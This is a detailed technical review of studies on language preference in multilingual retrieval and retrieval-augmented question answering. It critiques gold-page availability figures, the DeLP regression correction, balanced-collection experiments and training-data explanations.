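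The gold labels are the ID numbers of English Wikipedia pages. Each edition numbers its pages separately, so Park and colleagues had to find counterparts through the links between editions. They counted a question as having a gold page in Korean if the counterpart was in their copy of the Korean Wikipedia. They counted multiple gold passages from the same page as one.

Park and colleagues then divided by the number of questions across all 13 languages, which is 2,827 × 13 = 36,751. For English, this gives 26,934 / 36,751 = 73.29%. All 13 translations of a question have the same gold pages, so a question with a gold page in Korean should add 13 to the Korean total. Every total should therefore be a multiple of 13, but none of the seven published totals is. The English figure also conflicts with the paper's count of 2,404 questions with a gold page in the English edition, which is 85.0% of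 2,827.

The paper does not specify whether the non-English totals cover questions in all 13 languages or only one. If they cover only one, the correct denominator is 2,827 and the shares are 13 times as high.

| Edition | Questions with a gold page | Published share (of 36,751) | Share if the total covers one query language (of 2,827) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 513 | 1.40% | 18.1% |
| German | 435 | 1.18% | 15.4% |
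| Korean | 306 | 0.83% | 10.8% |
| Chinese | 287 | 0.78% | 10.2% |
| Arabic | 214 | 0.58% | 7.6% |
| Thai | 187 | 0.51% | 6.6% |

Another figure in the paper supports the higher shares. Park and colleagues mention 17,667 Korean gold passages, which is exactly 13 × 1,359, as it would be if they counted 1,359 passages once for each of the 13 query languages. For 306 questions, 1,359 passages is about 4.4 each, which is plausible. If the 306 already covered all 13 languages, there would be about 58 gold passages per question, which seems too many when Korean Wikipedia averages only two or three passages per article. One number in 13 is a multiple of 13, so the match could be a coincidence.

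On the higher figures, English Wikipedia is about 5 times as likely as the Japanese edition to have a gold page (85.0% versus 18.1%), rather than 50 times. The imbalance is still large, but other languages could have many more useful passages than the 50-fold gap implies. Park and colleagues also use gold availability to statistically correct language preference scores, so an error in the availability figures would affect the corrected scores too.

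Even the higher shares look too low. Chen found usable German articles for 93% of the sampled concepts. Those concepts are more general than the subjects of most search queries, but that hardly seems enough to explain a drop to 15%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that missing links between editions could lower their figures.

### A page is not the same as an answer

Park and colleagues warn that gold availability doesn't measure how many questions an edition can answer. The Korean article on pistachios would count as a gold page even if it didn't mention which country grows the most. A Korean article about Iranian farming could contain the answer and still not count, because its English counterpart has no gold label.

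To show that retrieval still helps in other languages, they compared answers with and without it. With retrieval, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 27.5 to 42.3 on Korean questions and from 30.6 to 45.6 on Arabic ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on Chinese questions barely changed (30.7 to 30.9). But their standard set-up searches the English Wikipedia along with the local one, so the gains could have come mostly from English passages.

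The Korean experiment by Chirkova and colleagues is more informative, because it tested each edition separately. Retrieval from the Korean Wikipedia alone improved the answers almost as much as retrieval from the English one, which would be very surprising if the Korean edition could help with fewer than 1% of the questions. Korean passages also help a model answer in Korean and spell names as the reference does, so some of the gain may not come from finding the fact. Still, the test suggests that the Korean Wikipedia contains answers to many questions for which no Korean gold page is recorded.

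### Why the benchmark's answers are mostly in English

Researchers took the benchmark's questions from English-language searches and its gold labels from English Wikipedia, which guarantees an advantage for English. A fact that appears only in the Korean Wikipedia can't get a gold label, and neither can a better explanation in a Korean article with no English counterpart. Gold availability will therefore always be higher for English than for any other language, even where another edition covers the subject better. Korean would have had the advantage if researchers had started from questions typed in Korean and labelled pages in the Korean Wikipedia. Ki and colleagues chose facts that the linked English articles lack, so their questions have the opposite skew.

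The English origin of the questions also affects which answers count as correct. One benchmark question asks who was president during the Korean War, and the reference answers are the American presidents Harry S. Truman and Dwight D. Eisenhower. A Korean speaker asking the translated question could easily mean Syngman Rhee, the president of South Korea. Park and colleagues report a case where their system retrieved a Korean-language passage about Rhee and gave his name, which was scored as wrong. A system that favours English sources can therefore look more accurate just because its answers fit the assumptions of the people who asked the original questions.

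### Questions about a particular place

To test whether local editions do better on local subjects, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assign each question to the language of the place or culture it was mainly about. For example, a question about when Hong Kong returned to China went to Chinese. Questions about English-speaking countries, or about no particular place, went to English. The team then counted how many questions had a gold page in the matching edition.

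The shares ranged from 6.67% for Chinese to 25.00% for Russian. Park and colleagues first describe them as the share of questions whose gold page exists in the local Wikipedia, and later as the share whose gold pages exist only there. The first description fits their method, but the second can hardly be right, because every gold label starts from an English page.

They don't give the number of questions in each group, but the percentages suggest that the groups were tiny. All eight match simple fractions:

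| Language | Share with a local gold page | Simplest matching fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 25.00% | 1/4 |
| French | 21.74% | 5/23 |
| Arabic | 21.43% | 3/14 |
| Spanish | 18.52% | 5/27 |
| German | 16.67% | 1/6 |
| Japanese | 14.29% | 1/7 |
| Korean | 12.50% | 1/8 |
| Chinese | 6.67% | 1/15 |

The real groups could be multiples of these sizes, such as 2 of 8 questions for Russian. But if each language had hundreds of questions, all eight percentages would be very unlikely to match fractions with denominators below 30. If the groups were as small as these fractions imply, one more Chinese question with a local gold page would have doubled the Chinese share.

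Whether local questions do better at all depends on the disputed denominator. The Korean share for local questions is 12.5%, which is 15 times the published figure for all questions (0.83%) and would be a strong local effect. But dividing by 2,827 puts the figure for all questions at 10.8%, close to the local share. With that denominator, the Japanese and Chinese shares are lower for local questions than for all questions. Only Arabic has a large increase, from 7.6% to 21.4%, which may be based on just three questions.

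## Is the preference for English real or a product of uneven text?

Researchers disagree about why English passages dominate the results. In 2025, Park and Lee concluded that retrievers prefer high-resource languages and the language of the question. In January 2026, they and two colleagues called the preference for English a myth. They now argue that retrievers return English passages mainly because the answers are in English, and that the real preference is for the language of the question.

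Counting the retrieved passages in each language can't show whether the preference for English is real. If the top results include no Korean passage, the retriever may have ranked one too low, or the collection may not contain one. For this reason, Jang and colleagues test only on collections with equivalent passages in several languages. Most of the evidence comes from Wikipedia, which lacks this equivalence, so researchers have to correct for the uneven text or build a different collection.

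### Correcting for uneven text with a regression

Park and colleagues use a statistical correction called DeLP (Debiased Language Preference). It starts from MLRS, which measures how far passages rise in the ranking after translation. They use a regression to predict each MLRS score from the circumstances of the search, and treat the unexplained part as the retriever's true preference.

For each combination of question language and passage language, the regression uses six predictors:

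- exposure, the passage language's average share of the first 50 results;
- collection size, which measures how much text the collection has in that language;
- the typical length of a passage in that language;
- gold availability in that language;
- cultural topic, the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini assigned to that language;
- same language, which is 1 if the question and passage languages match and 0 if they don't.

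The prediction is a weighted sum:

predicted = β₀ + β₁ log(exposure) + β₂ log(size) + β₃ log(length) + β₄ log(gold) + β₅ log(culture) + β₆ (same language)

The regression chooses the seven weights that minimise

Σ (MLRS − predicted)² + λ Σ β²

The first sum covers all pairs of languages (64 for eight languages). Minimising it alone would be ordinary regression. The second term penalises large weights, which makes this a ridge regression. The penalty helps when predictors rise and fall together, as they do here because English is at or near the top on most of them. Without it, the regression could give one predictor a huge positive weight and another a huge negative one. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. Park and colleagues use the same λ for all three embedding models but don't give its value.

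The final score is

DeLP = MLRS − predicted + average MLRS

For example, English passages have an MLRS of 44.4 for Korean questions, averaged over the three models. The published scores imply a prediction of 45.0 for this pair, so the real score is 0.6 below the prediction. DeLP is therefore 37.7, which is 0.6 below the average of 38.3 over all language pairs.

For questions in the other seven languages, the correction lowers the average English score from 46.4 to 39.7. Park and colleagues conclude that the preference for English is largely a by-product of which languages the evidence is written in.

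They also point out that translating Korean questions into English before the search raised the recall of gold pages from 15.6% to 24.8%. That fits their explanation, since most gold pages are in English and so match the language of the translated questions. But the questions were originally written in English, so translating them back may also restore wording that helps the search.

On their project page, Park and colleagues say that over 70% of the gold passages exist only in English Wikipedia. But the 73.29% in their paper includes questions that also have a gold page in another edition.

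### Does the correction remove the preference itself?

The main problem is that the exposure predictor comes from the retriever's own results. Suppose 40% of the useful passages in a collection are in English. One retriever returns 40% English passages, and another, which strongly prefers English, returns 80%. A regression that controls for each retriever's own English share will predict a high English score for the second retriever, leaving nothing to attribute to its real preference.

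This is a serious risk for DeLP because MLRS and exposure are almost the same thing. For one of the embedding models, their correlation is 0.994 before the correction and 0.142 after it. Park and colleagues present the drop as evidence that DeLP works, but any regression would produce one, even if the retriever strongly preferred English. The residuals of an ordinary regression are always uncorrelated with its predictors, and a ridge penalty changes this only somewhat.

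The published scores also suggest the correction is cruder than the formula implies. Subtracting MLRS from DeLP gives the size of the correction for each language pair.

| Passage language | Average correction, questions in other languages | Correction, questions in that language |
|---|---|---|
| English | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| Korean | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| Chinese | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| French | −2.0 | −3.7 |
| Japanese | +5.4 | +3.7 |
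| Italian | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Portuguese | −0.1 | +6.3 |
| Spanish | −1.5 | −3.1 |

The corrections in the middle column vary by less than 0.2 points from one question language to another. English passages lose 6.7 points whether the question is in Korean, French or Spanish. Exposure varies much more. Korean passages made up 1.6% of the results for English questions and 4.8% for Japanese ones, yet the two corrections are almost identical (2.73 and 2.71). Park and colleagues may have used one average exposure figure for each passage language. Either way, DeLP deducts a fixed amount from every English score. If a retriever preferred English for questions in every language, this deduction would hide it.

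### Which language scores highest after the correction?

Park and colleagues' scores don't support their claim that the strongest signal "consistently" moves to passages in the question's own language after the correction.

| Question language | Highest-scoring passage language before | Highest after | Question's own language after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English (56.8) | English (50.1) | 50.1 |
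| Korean | English (44.4) | Japanese (43.6) | 43.4 |
| Chinese | Chinese (45.8) | Chinese (50.6) | 50.6 |
| French | English (47.8) | English (41.2) | 40.1 |
| Japanese | Japanese (45.5) | Japanese (49.2) | 49.2 |
| Italian | English (47.3) | English (40.6) | 39.1 |
| Portuguese | English (47.2) | Portuguese (46.1) | 46.1 |
| Spanish | English (47.4) | English (40.7) | 38.2 |

After the correction, the question's own language ranks first in only four of the eight rows, and in three of those it already ranked first. English still ranks first for French, Italian and Spanish questions.

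Portuguese is the only language that moves into first place for questions in that language, and its score looks like an error. For six of the other languages, the correction is 1.4 to 1.7 points lower when the question is in the same language as the passages, and for English there is no difference. For Portuguese it is 6.4 points higher, and nothing in the method explains why. If its correction had matched those six, Portuguese would score about 38, behind English at 40.6. Even with the Portuguese score included, the average score for passages in the question's own language is 44.6 both before and after the correction.

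The corrected scores for Chinese are also hard to believe. For Spanish questions, Chinese passages score higher (40.4) than Spanish ones (38.2), although BGE-M3 filled 17.4% of the places with Spanish passages and 1.6% with Chinese ones. Park and colleagues attribute the high Chinese scores to the training data of models such as BGE-M3, 20.5% of which was Chinese. A simpler explanation is that the regression predicts an MLRS of about 32 for Chinese passages, while a random order of 50 results would give 34. A retriever with no preference would score above the prediction and appear to favour Chinese.

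Park and colleagues tested DeLP by moving the gold answers from Korean to English in steps while keeping the retriever's preference fixed. A score that measured only preference would have stayed the same. MLRS varied over a range of 10.35 points and DeLP over 9.56. The difference was statistically significant, but DeLP's correction removed only 7.6% of the variation.

DeLP therefore doesn't establish whether the English preference is real. The MLRS scores it starts from are close to what random ordering would produce, so they may contain little preference to measure, with or without a correction.

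### Giving each document a random language

Evening out the text before the search is more reliable. In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) did this with two United Arab Emirates government websites that publish the same content in English and Arabic. One contains 390 laws, and the other has travel information for different countries, such as visa rules and embassy contacts. For each document, they randomly chose the English or Arabic version for the collection and left the other out.

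They used DataMorgana, a program that generates test questions, to write about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on travel, each with an answer in a single document. They chose the language of each question at random, so about half the answers were in each language, whatever the language of the question. The equal-share, collection-share and useful-share baselines, which give conflicting results on Wikipedia, are all about 50% here.

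This random design is closer to a real company archive than the collections in *LANGSAE EDITING*, which contain every passage in every language. In an archive, a document often exists in only one language, so a system that fails to retrieve it also misses the answer.

The table gives the share of questions for which the first 20 results included a passage with the answer, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The margins of error are 2 to 5 points.

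| Collection and retriever | English question, English document | English question, Arabic document | Arabic question, Arabic document | Arabic question, English document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, BGE-M3 | 86% | 56% | 92% | 89% |
| Legal, Multilingual-E5 | 88% | 41% | 88% | 51% |
| Travel, BGE-M3 | 93% | 79% | 93% | 91% |
| Travel, Multilingual-E5 | 95% | 64% | 90% | 55% |

BGE-M3 often misses relevant documents only when the question is in English and the document is in Arabic. Arabic questions find English documents almost as often as Arabic ones. Multilingual-E5 fails both from English to Arabic and from Arabic to English.

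These search failures also made the answers less accurate. In the legal test with BGE-M3, the system answered 30% of English questions about Arabic documents correctly, compared with 67% or 68% for the other three combinations of question and document language. The answering model, Qwen-2.5-14B, couldn't make up for a failed search from memory, since it answered only 27% of the legal questions correctly without any passages.

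### Searching only in the right language

When BGE-M3 fails to retrieve an Arabic document that answers an English question, it may be bad at matching text across the two languages. Or it may match them well but give less relevant English passages even higher scores.

To find out which, Amiraz and colleagues restricted each search to the language of the document with the answer. This is a diagnostic test, since a real system wouldn't know that language in advance. If BGE-M3 couldn't match English questions to Arabic passages, it would still fail in an Arabic-only search. Instead, both retrievers succeeded about equally often for all four combinations of question and document language.

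The retrievers can therefore match across languages, but they fail when passages in different languages are ranked together. Suppose the right Arabic passage has a similarity of 0.70 to an English question and no other Arabic passage scores above 0.60. An Arabic-only search ranks the right passage first. In a mixed collection, 20 loosely related English passages with scores of 0.72 would push it out of the top 20.

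Having fewer competing passages doesn't explain the result, even though restricting the search removes about half of them and makes any search easier. BGE-M3 already found 86% of the English legal documents for English questions, so a smaller collection could raise that rate by at most 14 points. The rate for Arabic documents must have risen by about 30 points or more to reach a similar level. Retrieving ten passages from each language also recovered much of the loss, and doesn't require knowing where the answer is.

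### Separating English from the question's language

With two languages, a preference for English and a preference for the question's language work together on English questions and against each other on Arabic ones. If the two effects simply add up, the success rates are enough to separate them. Let EA be the success rate for English questions with Arabic documents, and likewise for the other combinations:

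English advantage = ½ [(EE − EA) + (AE − AA)]

Question-language advantage = ½ [(EE − EA) + (AA − AE)]

For BGE-M3 on the legal documents, the English advantage is ½ [(86 − 56) + (89 − 92)] = 13.5 points. The table gives all four results, with margins of error of about 3 to 4 points.

| Collection and retriever | English advantage | Question-language advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, BGE-M3 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
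| Legal, Multilingual-E5 | 5 | 42 |
| Travel, BGE-M3 | 6 | 8 |
| Travel, Multilingual-E5 | −2 | 33 |

BGE-M3 clearly favors English documents even though the text is balanced. Difficult Arabic text can't be the reason, because the restricted searches found Arabic documents about as easily as English ones. Multilingual-E5 favors English only slightly, if at all, but very strongly favors documents in the question's language.

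The BGE-M3 figures could also mean that the model favours English only when the question is in English and has no preference when the question is in Arabic. The two-language test can't distinguish this from a preference for English and a preference for the question's language that nearly cancel out on Arabic questions. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking Arabic questions about documents in English and French. Neither document language would match the question, so any remaining advantage for English would be a preference for English itself.

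The results also cover only two retrievers, one pair of languages and questions written by a program. Amiraz and colleagues had the program word half the questions similarly to the documents. Only questions in a document's language could repeat its words, which may have increased the advantage of documents in the question's language.

The size of the effect also depends on the text. The 56% for English questions about Arabic laws is far below the 86% that BGE-M3 reached with English queries in *SHIFT*, which used general reading passages. Amiraz and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia-based tests hide such weaknesses because these retrievers were trained on similar text.

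### Would passages in other languages give better answers?

A reranker that favours some languages harms the answers only if it leaves out better passages in others. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this loss. They took the 50 candidates that BGE-M3 had retrieved for each MKQA question, grouped them by language, and had the reranker choose up to five from each group. The answering model then wrote a separate answer for each language. They scored each answer against the reference answer and kept the best.

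With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score over 13 question languages rose from 48.9 with the usual five passages to 63.6. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 46.7 to 61.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that the candidate passages already contained the necessary information and that the reranker's language bias kept it from reaching the answering model.

But the comparison is unfair to the usual system, which gets one attempt at each question. The alternative gets an attempt for every language among the candidates, possibly as many as 13, and the researchers use the correct answer to choose the winner. This raises the score even if language makes no difference.

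If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the best of six independent attempts is correct with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If a quarter of the questions were like this and the model scored the same on every attempt at the rest, taking the best of six would raise the average by 0.25 × (88 − 30) = 14.5 points. Chance could therefore produce almost all of Llama's 14.7-point gain without any language bias.

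The inflation could be smaller than in this example because real attempts are not independent. The same model writes every answer, and the passages overlap in content. However, character 3-gram recall gives partial credit, so keeping the best answer also selects the spelling of a name that happens to be closest to the reference.

The results for English questions suggest the inflation is substantial. Their score rose from 70.1 to 79.3, although a bias towards English should do little harm when the question and most of the gold pages are in English. Arabic questions gained more, from 32.7 to 53.6. This could be a sign of language bias, but the model also had more room to improve on Arabic, and its answers may vary more from one attempt to the next.

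The five passages in the usual set-up are also often in several languages, while the alternative produces each answer from passages in one language. If the answering model handles mixed-language passages poorly, separating them by language would improve the answers even with an unbiased reranker.

A fair test would give both sides the same number of attempts. Researchers could randomly split the same 50 candidates into groups of the same sizes as the language groups, rerank each group, write an answer from each, and again keep the best. If the random groups also reached about 63.6, the gain would not be evidence of language bias. If the language groups did clearly better, researchers could then check how much of the difference comes from not mixing languages. Wang and colleagues don't report such a control.

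They also find that the best answers come from many languages and take this as evidence that useful passages are widely spread. However, when several languages tie for the best score, their method divides the credit equally. If the model can answer correctly from memory, whichever passages it is given, every language in the pool gets credit. The same happens if every attempt scores zero, unless they excluded those questions, which they don't mention doing. Both cases make the useful passages look more evenly spread than they are.

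Their other evidence is that the reranker's relevance scores barely predict answer quality, with correlations below 0.2. But these correlations are calculated across different questions. A reranker could rank each question's passages correctly and still have a low correlation, because some questions are harder to answer than others.

Wang and colleagues also trained the BGE reranker to choose passages that lead to good answers, which raised the Llama score by only one point, to 49.9. Better training might achieve more, but so far most of the 14.7-point gain has not been achieved in practice.

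### How much of the preference for English is left?

The evidence for a preference for the question's language is strong. Amiraz and colleagues found a preference of 8 to 42 points with both retrievers and both collections, although the text was balanced. Park and Lee's counts from Wikipedia agree with this finding. DeLP adds little evidence because its average for matching languages is the same as before the correction. The test by Wang and colleagues wasn't designed to measure this preference.

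Whether there is also a preference for English depends on the retriever. BGE-M3, the retriever Park and colleagues use, has an English advantage on balanced text, so calling the preference a "myth" is too strong in its case. For Multilingual-E5, the evidence of a preference is weak on one collection and absent on the other.

Neither retriever favoured English over the question's own language, although Park and Lee believed that retrievers often do. In the balanced collections, the retrievers returned Arabic documents for Arabic questions at least as often as English ones. Searches of Wikipedia with Korean questions return more English passages than Korean ones, most likely because the collection has about 16 times as many passages in English.

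None of these studies measures how much of the English share of passages retrieved from Wikipedia comes from the amount of English text available and how much from the retriever. The balanced test by Amiraz and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only Arabic and English, and its legal and travel results for BGE-M3 differ by a factor of two. Applying either figure to Korean or Finnish questions answered from Wikipedia would be guesswork.

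## Why does a passage's language affect its rank?

An embedding is supposed to represent a text's meaning, but it also encodes the text's language, so two Korean texts get more similar embeddings than their content justifies. To test this explanation, one team removed language signals from finished embeddings, and another retrained a model on translations. Both changes reduced the preference for passages in the query's language. Other proposed causes include the large share of English in training data, differences in script and a lack of labelled examples. The evidence for those causes comes from correlations or from comparing models that differ in many ways.

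### Language inside an embedding

Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first two represent the topic, and the third is positive for Korean and negative for English. All the embeddings in this example have length 7, so multiplying two embeddings number by number, adding the products and dividing by 49 gives their cosine similarity.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the question | Similarity without the third number |
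|---|---|---|---|
| Korean question about pistachio harvests | (6, 2, 3) | | |
| English passage with the answer | (6, 2, −3) | 31/49 = 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Korean passage about pistachio ice cream | (2, 6, 3) | 33/49 = 0.67 | 0.60 |

The English passage matches the topic perfectly, but the irrelevant Korean passage ranks higher because it also matches the language.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the embedding represents language. If w is the language part's share of the squared length (here 9/49, or 0.18), then

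similarity = (1 − w) × topic similarity + w, for a passage in the question's language

similarity = (1 − w) × topic similarity − w, for a passage in the other language

A Korean passage outranks a more relevant English one whenever their topic similarities differ by less than 2w / (1 − w), which is 0.45 in this example. Language therefore determines the order mainly when the two similarities are close. If the system searches only English passages, they all lose the same w, so their order depends on topic alone. This would explain why Amiraz and colleagues found that searches restricted to one language worked well.

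The example produces a preference for the question's language but not for English. A preference for English would require some languages to have more similar language parts than others. If the language part of a Korean text were closer to an English text's than to a Finnish text's, Korean questions would favour English passages over Finnish ones. Real embeddings also spread the language signal over many numbers instead of one, which makes it harder to find and remove.

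### Removing the language signal

*LANGSAE EDITING* reports a test of multilingual-E5 that used 900 Chinese questions and a pool of 4,880 Belebele passages, with every passage in ten languages. The first 20 results contained an average of 17.4 wrong passages, and 97.7% of these were in Chinese. An even mix of languages would have been 10% Chinese.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding of 1,024 numbers as a list of 262,144 features, most of them zero, and converts the list back into an embedding. They set to zero the features active in at least 99.9% of sample texts in a language, then rebuilt the embeddings. The Chinese share of the wrong passages fell to 40.4%. The number of correct passages in the first 20 results rose from 2.6 to 6.8, out of a possible 10.

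Two controls make it unlikely that just any change to the embeddings would have had this effect. The first 20 results contained an average of 2.7 correct passages when the researchers rebuilt the embeddings without removing any features, and 3.7 when they removed the directions in which embeddings vary most, regardless of what those directions represent.

The removed features may not represent only language. Removing just the features specific to a single language lowered average recall across all ten languages from 49.6% to 47.0%. Recall rose to 62.8% only when the researchers also removed features that were almost always active in two or more languages. Those features could mark a group of languages that share a script, or differ in strength between languages, but they could also have nothing to do with language. In the researchers' plots, embeddings rebuilt from only the removed features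 still formed separate clusters for each language, which is some evidence that the features do represent language. Zeroing the same number of other common features would be a more direct check.

The result also depends on the model. With jina-embeddings-v3, the same procedure raised average recall only from 53.9% to 54.2%. That model already found twice as many correct passages for Chinese questions, so it may have had less language signal to remove. But it still missed almost half of the correct passages, and the language features this method detects explain hardly any of those failures.

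### What contrastive training teaches

Embedding models acquire their sense of similarity mostly through contrastive training. Each training example pairs a text, such as a question, with a matching passage. Training adjusts the model so that matching pairs get more similar embeddings and mismatched ones get less similar embeddings. The mismatched passages are usually the ones that belong to other questions in the same batch. Chen and colleagues used batches of up to 67,200 pairs in the first training stage of BGE-M3. For each question, training tries to minimise

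loss = −log [exp(s₊ / τ) / Σ exp(s / τ)]

Here s₊ is the question's similarity to the right passage, and the sum covers the right passage and all the wrong ones. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly training focuses on the highest-scoring wrong passages.

The languages in the batch determine whether this removes a language signal. Suppose a Korean question has a similarity of 0.7 to the right passage and 0.6 to a wrong one, τ is 0.1, and the language signal adds 0.1 to the similarity of any Korean passage.

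| Right passage | Wrong passage | Loss without the language signal | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Korean | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Korean | English | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| English | Korean | 0.31 | 0.69 |

When the right and wrong passages are both in Korean, the extra 0.1 cancels out, so training has no effect on the signal. When only the right passage is in Korean, the signal lowers the loss and training strengthens it. Training weakens the signal only when the right passage is in another language and a wrong one is in Korean.

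A model trained mostly on same-language pairs rarely has to compare a relevant passage in another language with an irrelevant one in the question's language. It can therefore become very good at searching Korean text with Korean questions and English text with English questions, but still rank a mixture of the two badly.

### The training data of BGE-M3

Park and colleagues attribute BGE-M3's high English and Chinese scores to its training data, which they say is 43.9% English and 20.5% Chinese. These figures probably come from Chen and colleagues' chart of the first training stage, which used 1.2 billion pairs of texts without relevance labels. The shares are compatible with Chen and colleagues' list of sources, in which about 28% of the pairs came from sources only in English or Chinese, and 40% from multilingual sources that include both.

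The other 32%, or 391 million pairs, matched sentences with their translations, but covered only 2,655 of the 18,721 possible language pairs. For most language pairs, such as two small languages from different continents, the model was probably trained on no direct translations and has to relate the two through a third language. If that language is usually English, other languages could end up closer to English than to each other, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

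The second stage used labelled data, in which each question comes with a relevant passage, and was much more lopsided. It had about 1.1 million English examples and 387,000 Chinese ones, while the two main multilingual datasets, MIRACL and Mr. TyDi, contributed a total of 89,000. Including a set of long documents with questions written by GPT-3.5, about 93% of the labelled examples were in English or Chinese, and all other languages together had at most 110,000. The labelled datasets also pair questions with passages in the same language, so this stage did little to train the model to find an English answer to a Korean question.

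English was the largest language in BGE-M3's training data, but that does not by itself explain why the model favours English. Chinese had the second-largest share, yet BGE-M3 retrieved few Chinese Wikipedia passages for questions in other languages. A proper test would train the same model on several mixes of languages and compare the results. Chen and colleagues left out the 1.2 billion unlabelled pairs, which lowered the average score from 69.2 to 66.1, but they measured this only on searches within a single language.

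More training text seems to help with low-resource languages. In the English Wikipedia test, multilingual-E5 found answers to only 28.1% of Khmer questions, while BGE-M3 found them for 68.6%. Chen and colleagues credit BGE-M3's broad training data, although the two models also differ in other ways. *ML-Embed* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that set records on 9 of 17 groups of tests and do particularly well in low-resource languages. Poor results in these languages are therefore not inevitable, but good average scores don't show how a model ranks passages in a collection that mixes languages.

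### Retraining a model on translations

The best evidence that training pairs matter comes from Goworek and colleagues, who compared the same models before and after further contrastive training. They started with XLM-R, which had never been trained for search and mostly returned documents in the question's language. They trained separate copies on three kinds of pairs:

- words used in the same or a different sense;
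- sentences and their translations, with up to 1,000 for each pair of languages;
- questions and relevant documents, mostly in different languages.

The translations and the question-document pairs both made the mix of retrieved languages much more even. They also made XLM-R far better at finding the right document.

| Training pairs | Right Wikipedia document in the first 100 results | Right web passage in the first 100 results |
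|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Words | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Translated sentences | 13.7% | 68.0% |
| Questions and documents | 21.2% | 77.1% |

The translated sentences contained no questions or relevance labels, so XLM-R wasn't directly learning to search, but its language preference still shrank. This suggests that learning to match texts across languages is enough to reduce the preference. Researchers could test this by training another copy on the same number of sentence pairs in a single language. If the preference also shrank in that copy, contrastive training in general would be the cause.

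The experiment provides less evidence about retrievers already in use. Nomic, which drew on all languages almost evenly from the start, changed little with further training. Goworek and colleagues did not retrain Multilingual-E5, which was nearly as biased as word matching even though it had been trained for search in more than 100 languages. Training for search therefore does not remove the preference by itself.

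Rerankers don't compare two finished embeddings, so they need a separate explanation. They also learn from labelled pairs, and the choice of wrong passages can greatly affect how well they rank. When Goworek and colleagues trained XLM-R as a reranker with randomly chosen wrong passages, it placed the right web passage in the top 10 for 16.1% of questions. The figure was 83.4% when the wrong passages resembled a good answer.

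Random wrong passages are usually about something else, so a reranker can reject them without learning fine distinctions. But on the Wikipedia documents, training with the harder examples didn't improve accuracy (30.2%, compared with 35.0% for the random ones). The published Wikipedia scores for individual language pairs are all multiples of 10, which suggests only about ten questions per pair. These tests measured accuracy and didn't count the languages of the top passages, so they don't show whether training data causes rerankers' language preference.

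### Poor understanding or a preference for English?

A model might rank a Hindi passage too low because it interprets Hindi poorly, or because it favours English even though it can interpret both. Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) tried to separate these explanations with image captions in *MultiInpaintCOCO*. Each of their 953 examples has two nearly identical pictures, each with its own caption. In one example, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in one picture and a giraffe in the other. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions into 13 languages.

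The first test measures understanding by having the model match pictures and captions within one language. An example counts as correct only if every match is right. In the second test, the model sees one picture with a correct caption in one language and an incorrect caption in another. If the model understood both languages equally well and had no preference, it would wrongly choose an English caption over a Greek one as often as the reverse.

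Averaged over 12 models, the errors favoured English over every other language. The difference was largest for Azerbaijani (0.24) and averaged 0.09 over all 13 languages. A value of 0 means no net preference. Manea and colleagues interpret this as an active preference for English. For Azerbaijani, though, poor understanding could have the same effect. The wrong English caption still describes almost everything in the picture, so a model that barely understands the correct Azerbaijani caption may well choose the English one.

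The results for Gemma 3, a language model from Google that accepts images, are harder to explain this way. In the first test, it did slightly better in Greek (58.7%), Ukrainian (59.4%) and Arabic (58.1%) than in English (56.9%). But when the captions were in different languages, it had the strongest English preference of all the models and tended to reject captions in those three languages. Qwen 3, a comparable model from Alibaba, had almost no preference. Since Gemma 3 was no worse at matching captions in Greek than in English, its preference for English must have another cause.

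The English instructions given to models like Gemma 3 might have made them more likely to choose English captions, but the pattern was similar with French instructions. The preference nearly disappeared when the wrong caption described an unrelated picture. As in the vector example, language mattered mainly when the two options were close.

Seven of the 12 models were dual encoders, which embed pictures and captions separately, much as a retriever embeds questions and passages. They generally preferred English less than models like Gemma 3 did. One dual encoder, NLLB-SigLIP Base, was biased against European languages. Another, MEXMA-SigLIP 2, had little preference for English but tended to reject Hindi captions, although it understood Hindi as well as English. The sizes of these preferences don't carry over to retrievers, which rank passages rather than captions, but the results show that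 a model can understand a language well and still rank text in it too low.

Manea and colleagues found that the amount of web text in a language was the best predictor of the models' accuracy in that language, with an average correlation of 0.56. This is weak support for the idea that scarce training data causes language preference. The correlation is based on at most 14 languages and concerns accuracy in the first test, which can be a poor guide to preference, as the Gemma 3 results show. MEXMA-SigLIP 2 also scored 65.7% in Azerbaijani, almost as high as in English, although Azerbaijani had the least web text of the languages in the study.

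### Scripts, shared words and tokens

BGE-M3 can score passages both by shared words and by embeddings, so comparing the two methods helps test how much shared words and scripts matter. When Chen and colleagues searched the English Wikipedia by shared words, the first 100 results included an answer for 62.4% of Dutch questions and 23.5% of Arabic ones. With embeddings, the rates were 77.4% and 71.1%. Embeddings reduced the gap from 39 points to 6, which removes most of the disadvantage of a different script, at least when all the passages are in English.

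A passage's language may still affect its rank when the retriever is an embedding model. Goworek and colleagues found that the embedding model Nomic did better when the question and document were in related languages, with correlations of 0.74 on the Wikipedia documents and 0.71 on the web passages. They describe embedding models as less dependent on language similarity than BM25, but BM25's correlations on this measure were lower (0.64 and 0.55). Related languages often share a script, many words and a similar amount of training data, so we can't tell from the correlations which of these matters.

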